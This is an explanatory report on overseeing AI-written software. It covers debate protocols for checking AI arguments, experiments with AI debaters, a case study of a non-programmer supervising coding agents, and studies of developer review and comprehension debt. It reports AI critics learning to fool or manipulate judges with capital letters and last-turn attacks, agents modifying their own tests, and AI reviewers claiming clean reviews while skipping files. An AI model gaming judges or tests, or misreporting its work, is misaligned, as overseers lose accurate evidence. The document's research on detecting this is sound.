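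One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that the critic can check every step and show the judge any that is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed one such protocol, doubly-efficient debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols that need only one AI system for certain computations. For software, writing everything out would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. That gives up the main attraction of debate, that nobody has to go through the whole argument.

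### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the critic does not have to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover (Alice), defends an answer, while the other, the estimator (Bob), only gives probabilities.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave to her answer.
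2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with what his new ones imply for the same claim. On average, Alice earns the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
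5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides the last claim. Alice earns or loses the difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses. The stakes rise at each level, so the judge's ruling counts most.

Suppose Alice claims, correctly, that customers cannot see each other's data. She says the system has three safeguards, any two of which would be enough, and all three work. There is one split before the judge decides. For an argument of this form, the protocol scales the rewards in step 1 by 0.44, in step 4 by 0.67 and in step 6 by 1. The table shows what Alice earns on average.

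| Bob's probabilities | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Alice's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% for the claim and for each safeguard | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10% for the claim, then 100% for each safeguard | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10% for the claim, then 20% for each safeguard | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Bob is penalised least if he is honest. If he lies about the claim and then tells the truth about the safeguards, he contradicts himself and is penalised in step 4. If he lies consistently, he is penalised when the judge rules.

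Now suppose that Alice's claim is false. Her argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but one is false and nobody knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without finding the flaw. He gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%, adding that exactly one is false. These answers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in steps 1 and 4. If she then says that 90% is too low for some subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero.

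### What the theorem requires and guarantees

Unfortunately, Bob could give the same answers if all ten subclaims were true. Alice would then gain only 0.1 from the judge's ruling. With five levels of ten subclaims, Bob could spread his doubt so thinly that his last probability was off by only 1 in 100,000. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*:

```
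If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,
the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.
```

This must hold however the errors are combined. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If there are three safeguards and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question in it, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if Alice sometimes gives wrong answers, some version of Bob can hold her average to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. Training that reached the right equilibrium would therefore produce an Alice who answers nearly all questions correctly. Only the first result requires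 stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

The guarantee about Bob has practical limits. The bound on the computation he needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each split must produce only a few. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him from the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so training would have to find him some other way. In 2026, three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

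Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. He suggested using similar models for both and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from. This difference in knowledge matters for deliberately hidden flaws, because a builder that planted one knows where it is.

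### Whether this solves the practical problem

Barnes admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the problem was how to accept honest arguments, since an overseer could always have stayed safe by rejecting every suspicious one. She wrote that the new protocol does not solve the examples from her experiments. She also doubted that everything a model knows has a compact, stable argument behind it. For example, a model that had learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation might translate a sentence correctly but be unable to show that the translation is right.

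Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that only honest arguments need be affected, so the result should still change their minds considerably. Irving agreed with Barnes that the field needed better experiments with people. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

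The disagreement is mostly about which problem matters more. Knowing that lying would not benefit an AI system is valuable for training it. An overseer who has to accept or reject a finished codebase also needs to know how often the rules would reject sound work. That depends on how many true claims about software have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

### A protocol that needs less from the critic

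*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities and payments with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, and if a calculation confirms this, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, weighted by the same calculation, and the debate continues from there. The judge decides the last subclaim reached.

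Suppose Alice needs a majority of 99 pieces of evidence to support a claim, and she says 66 are in her favour. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be false too, so Bob has a 26% chance of choosing a false one at random. With three levels of this kind, the full argument would contain about 970,000 small claims. A single debate would expose a false claim about 1.7% of the time, so 175 debates would expose it with 95% probability. If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 were in her favour, Bob could win by pointing out that a single error would overturn her majority.

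Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. As with the random checks of encoded proofs described earlier, a lie about the conclusion forces Alice to lie in many places.

The new protocol handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for each question instead of on average over many. Honesty is also the best strategy for both systems whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier theorem Bob has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

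They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. Finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^*d* questions. If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the judge might as well check all of them.

### Experiments with models as debaters

Most experiments on long material have used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of several thousand words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and reports that debaters who had read a passage helped judges who couldn't see it, but that the advantage shrank when judges could read it too. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the relevant evidence. That would be useful to an overseer of a million lines, most of which are in effect hidden. *Training Language Models to Win Debates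 With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) showed that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win such debates.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models for prover-estimator debate on QuALITY passages, but the models learned neither role. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% in the published debate. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn. That may be right, but their models had only one to eight billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they did not test any obfuscated arguments. Their models also could not split a claim coherently, so the results are poor evidence of how debate would go between models that can.

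Elasky and colleagues tested stronger models on programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge could see the whole task. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Removing all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an overseer may get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

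In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It started low because the study was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. But guessing would give 50%, so even the improved accuracy is far too low for approving software. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

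Training can also teach critics to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe training models on mathematics problems with another model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. But critics also wrote in capital letters and insisted there were catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early trials that didn't limit the length of the critic's visible output, so the researchers had to impose a limit.

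Critics learned similar habits in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026). Some first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in their final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even as the solutions improved. Longer debates may help, since *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* reports that extra rounds made judges harder to exploit on programming, puzzle and Lean tasks.

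Requiring a failing test for each objection to code, as suggested earlier for AI reviewers' reports, would limit such tricks. But it would also silence an honest critic who cannot locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

### Which questions about a codebase suit debate

If one split is enough to reach questions the judge can decide, a claim's ρ shows roughly how many debates it takes, on average, to expose a lie. The table gives ρ for five claims about the million-line codebase.

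| Alice's claim | What she must show | ρ |
|---|---|---:|
| Some input makes the system erase an invoice too early | One example | 1 |
| Customer data is safe because any two of three safeguards are enough | All three safeguards work | 1.5 |
| At least 1,800 of the 2,000 modules have accurate documentation | A list of 1,940 that do | 14 |
| No module leaks customer data | All 2,000 modules are safe | 2,000 |
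| No module misunderstands another | All 20,000 interface assumptions hold | 20,000 |

A claim that a flaw exists is the easiest to settle, because one example proves it. Claims about most of the system also suit debate if they leave a good margin. In the documentation example, if fewer than 1,800 modules have accurate documentation, at least 141 of the 1,940 on Alice's list must be wrong. Checking 40 random modules from the list has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. This check is only a well-planned random sample, and the overseer hardly needs debaters for a question with a single level.

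The most important safety claims are often that something never happens anywhere in the artefact. Debate helps least with these claims, because a single bad module makes them false. Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the number of things to compare, but every assumption still has to hold. Formal proofs suit such claims much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

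A builder can also change the software to make a safety claim more stable. If customer data is exposed, at least two of the three claims about safeguards must be false, so a claim picked at random is false at least two times in three, even if the safeguards tend to fail together. This gives a ρ of 1.5, but only if the judge can assess each safeguard directly. If a safeguard works only when all 2,000 modules call it correctly, that requirement has a ρ of 2,000, and the whole argument can need about 3,000 debates. The builder can avoid this by making the database itself refuse every request for another customer's records, so that the claim concerns one piece of code.

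Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. It probably has many bugs, but neither the author nor the reviewer can say where. Under their rules, Bob can give the code a low probability of being correct, and Alice cannot gain by insisting that it works. An overseer could apply the same policy when a critic can say only that there is a flaw somewhere, and send the code back to be rebuilt unless the builder can offer a machine-checkable proof or an argument that holds despite a few mistakes. The overseer would also reject some sound code, but that is a much smaller loss when an AI system can rewrite it in a few hours.

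## What the person who signs off still has to know

Someone eventually has to accept or reject the artefact. That person has usually read little of the code and relies on proofs, reviews, samples and tests done by other people or AI systems. Some people in this position have no software training and used coding agents to build systems they could not have written themselves.

### An operator without software training

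*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that helps a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and also handles access control, backups and audits. Coding agents wrote it under an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of decision logs, audit reports and incident records.

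Her workflow developed by trial and error. A typical change eventually went like this:

1. The main agent read a rulebook, a task list and some reusable instructions, because each session started without any memory of the last.
2. The operator described what she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests.
4. A separate agent that had not seen the conversation reviewed the change.
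5. The operator tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system.
6. She decided whether to release it to the live system.

She also occasionally had fresh agents audit wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question separately to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The operator delegated the coding and most of the technical review, but kept the decisions about what to build, which lessons went into the rulebook and what went live. This seems a sensible use of limited attention, because a bad suggestion does little harm until somebody adopts it, while a bad rule in the rulebook affects every later session. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents from accessing live data, so this restriction did not depend on the agents following instructions.

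"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. To check a test, she had the failure it was meant to catch recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. This is the idea behind mutation testing. When she confirmed a bug, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar bugs elsewhere and record any lesson.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up in this way with four public references, including two lists of common web security risks and the relevant parts of a US health-privacy rule. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), even though nobody had consulted the references when creating them. That is impressive for someone without training, although the AI models may well have learned the lists during their own training. The other 15 items had no check, and having a check for a risk does not mean that the check works.

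### Checks that gave false reassurance

The operator could judge a page by trying it in staging. She could not see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, so she depended on other software to monitor such things. This is where the clearest failures occurred:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but never established that a usable backup existed.
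- An audit stopped running without producing any failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operation.

A pass rate can be misleading if it counts only the checks that returned a result. If a system has 50 checks, of which 38 pass, two fail and ten never run, the reported pass rate is 95% (38 of 40), although only 76% of the 50 checks passed. If the two failing checks then crash before returning a result, the reported rate rises to 100%.

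Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, and an overseer can turn these concerns into questions about any check. The remedies in the table are ordinary engineering practice, and the case study did not test them.

| Question | What went wrong on the platform | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it observe the outcome itself? | Monitors watched steps in the backup process | Restore a backup on a spare machine and compare the records |
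| Did it run? | An audit stopped unnoticed | Raise an alarm when no new dated result arrives |
| Are missing results visible? | The report ignored checks that returned nothing | Divide by the number of checks that should have run |
| What can it trigger? | A monitor kept "repairing" healthy work | Let it alert a person, who decides on the repair |

The same questions apply to AI reviewers. An agent that reports a clean review may have left files unopened, as most of the agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment did. Comparing a list of the files it opened with a list of all the files would show which ones it skipped.

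The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. One case can show that a backup monitor can mislead people in this way, but not that the workflow as a whole is good enough. The study had no comparison group, so it does not establish that the workflow reduced defects in the platform, or that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The operator had helped to create both the platform and its oversight process, so she may have judged them too favourably. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it, so they may have missed the same kinds of error. The records could include only the failures that somebody noticed.

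### How experienced developers oversee agents

Professional developers can read the code but don't always. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with coding agents and surveyed 99 others. "Vibe" in the title means trusting the agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully. All 13 kept control of the design, the implementation or both. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. In the survey, 65 respondents mentioned their own expertise as critical to using agents well.

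Whether the developers read the code depended on how well they knew the field. The nine who had agents write code in their own field reviewed every change, while the three who did so in an unfamiliar field mostly watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. (The remaining developer wrote his own code.) People may therefore rely most on a program's visible behaviour when they are least able to guess what it doesn't show. Thirteen people is a small sample, the survey recruited people already interested in AI tools, and agents have become much more capable since.

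Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan and splitting the task into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the results, they often took shortcuts:

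- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a library or language they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code rather than laziness. That is fair, but each one replaces what matters with something easier to check, as the backup monitors did. One developer was also more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because models' errors are often correlated.

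One participant read and approved every line of code, because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how it works. Another said that if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, they could treat the source code as a "complete black box" and have AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

It is hard to tell whether human review is getting weaker overall. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests in public projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than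 human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

### Comprehension debt

*Comprehension debt* is the gap between the code a team is responsible for and the code it understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) attributes the term to Jason Gorman. It extends the older idea of technical debt, in which a team saves time now by taking a shortcut that makes later work harder. With comprehension debt, the extra work comes when the team has to repair or change code that nobody understands.

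Some writers use *cognitive debt* for much the same thing, and others use it for a decline in people's own thinking skills. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding. Storey acknowledges that no single developer ever understood the whole of a large system. The gap in understanding can now grow faster, and it is harder to notice.

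*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for ten hours a week covers 4,000 lines. If an agent adds 15,000 lines a week, the unread code grows by 11,000 lines a week, or more than half a million a year. It would grow more slowly if the agent also replaced old code, but the reviewer may not understand every line they read.

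Teams often take on this debt knowingly. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt there was no choice except to keep going. Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to AI and relying on tests to catch its mistakes. Another approach is to keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure in good order so that AI can regenerate the code when necessary. In a survey of 80 practitioners, 53.9% rated the first approach effective and 67.1% the second. Most practices for other problems scored higher, so few people seem to regard this one as solved.

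The amount of code AI wrote is a poor measure of the debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that people can delegate heavily and still keep the debt low by testing, explaining and maintaining the results, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt. An overseer could therefore list the components whose failure would do the most harm and ask who can explain each one.

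### What people understand of code an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how using an agent affects understanding. It gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a tic-tac-toe variant played on a five-by-five board with two moves per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

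The students then answered 12 unexpected questions about their own code. They could see only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which functions and other elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | Below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
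| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so agent users barely recognised their own code. But they predicted what a change would do as well as the others did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Agent users had completed the first task faster and more accurately, but they now scored only about four percentage points higher than chatbot users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20.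 These estimates are less certain than the comparison between groups, because the researchers could not assign understanding at random.

How people reviewed the agent's changes may matter too. Students who at least sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sometimes let changes through automatically by sending the next prompt. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group already knew more about web development.

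The participants were students working on a tiny program, and the agent used GPT-4.1, now an old model. A better agent might write clearer code, or it might give people even less reason to look at the code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a smaller difference when the code was a single short method. Each of their 35 participants wrote one Java method alone and another with a chatbot, and both had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the chatbot and 66.9% in the unseen code. With the chatbot, they programmed about ten minutes faster on average and took only half a minute longer to search for errors.

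Part of the difference came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the chatbot-assisted code. Someone who signs off a large AI-built system usually has no such memories, so the result for unseen code is the most relevant. Participants missed a third of the errors in one short method, even though they knew it contained some. About 13% of the places they marked as errors in that code were actually correct, compared with 2% in code they had written alone.

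### Whether checks can replace understanding

Some developers compare worrying about comprehension debt to worrying about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In the 1950s, programmers wrote many of those instructions by hand. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees recalled that people at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but that most eventually stopped. The interviewee predicted that the same would happen with AI.

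The history of compilers partly supports this. Ferris and Bonilla recount that people came to trust compilers because of other kinds of evidence. Researchers proved compilers correct, wrote standard test suites, checked individual translations and compared the results of different compilers on random programs. Almost nobody who relies on a compiler today understands the machine code it produces.

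A compiler starts from source code with an exact meaning, while a coding agent has to guess what people want from incomplete instructions. Ferris and Bonilla add that agents act in environments that change as they work, and may modify their own tests. Programmers who ignore the machine code still understand the source code. For AI-built software, the equivalent of source code would be a specification, which for a large commercial system could be too long for anyone to check reliably. Millions of people also use the same compiler and can report its faults, whereas a new application has no such history of use.

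The analogy works best when the claim is short and a machine can check all of it, as with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even then, people have to understand the claim.

Most evidence about software is less complete, and people need to know something about the system to judge that evidence. Someone has to know how backups can fail to see that a finished backup process does not guarantee a usable backup. They also have to know how many results to expect before they can notice that ten are missing. In the healthcare case, the operator learned these things without software training, so line-by-line understanding was not necessary. But she learned them as failures exposed weaknesses in the checks, which would be too late if the first failure were a catastrophe.

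Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers who focus on a system's intent and architecture can build up comprehension debt even when they review carefully. They base this hypothesis on what practitioners write online and have not measured the effect. The hypothesis fits what several of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees said about the importance of low-level details.

The person who signs off needs enough understanding to tell what the evidence could have missed. For software without a complete proof, that usually means knowing the main flows, the worst ways the system could fail and what each check cannot detect. One way to test this is to have them write down, before seeing any results, what the system will do if the backup disk is full, if a customer closes an account on billing night, or if the payment service confirms the same payment twice. An engineer then tries each case in staging.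 A wrong prediction means either the system has a flaw or the person has misunderstood it, and they should find out which before signing.

### The sign-off record

A written record can show what the person is accepting and why. It needs five entries: the claim, the evidence for it, how much that evidence covers, the assumptions it depends on, and what nobody has examined. The example below returns to the million-line codebase and the law requiring the company to keep invoices for seven years.

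| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 of the system never erases an invoice that is less than seven years old. |
| Evidence | An engineer traced backwards from all four commands that can erase an invoice, and found and fixed a mistake in the tool that merges accounts. Tests show that all four now refuse to erase a recent invoice. Each test failed when the engineer removed the age check it covers. |
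| Coverage | The engineer read about 4,000 lines in 40 of the 2,000 modules. A model searched all 2,000 for other commands that erase invoices and found none. |
| Assumptions | The search missed nothing. The live database has the same deletion settings as the staging copy. The server's clock is right. |
| Unexamined | Whether the database deletes invoices automatically when someone deletes a customer. Whether administrators can erase invoices directly. |

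The claim should be specific enough that someone could prove it wrong, unlike "the system is safe." The signer should know who or what produced the evidence and whether the builder had any influence over it. For each automatic check, the signer should also have answers to the four questions from the healthcare case. Coverage figures should always include the total as well as the part examined, so that the signer can see when checks never ran.

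A signer who writes down the assumptions and the unexamined part often finds something that is easy to fix. In this example, an engineer could compare the two databases' settings in a few minutes, and could delete a customer in staging to see whether that customer's invoices are deleted too. If they are, the claim is false and the signer should not approve it.

Some gaps will remain, but the signer can limit the harm they might do. The company could keep a separate copy of every invoice where neither the system nor its administrators can erase it, so that a mistake would not be permanent. The record should also list the changes that would make it expire and require someone to check the claim again: a change to any of the 40 modules, a new command that erases invoices, or a change to the database's settings.

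The signer should be able to explain every entry without asking the builder. If they cannot explain a piece of evidence, they should move it to the unexamined part until someone they trust has checked it.
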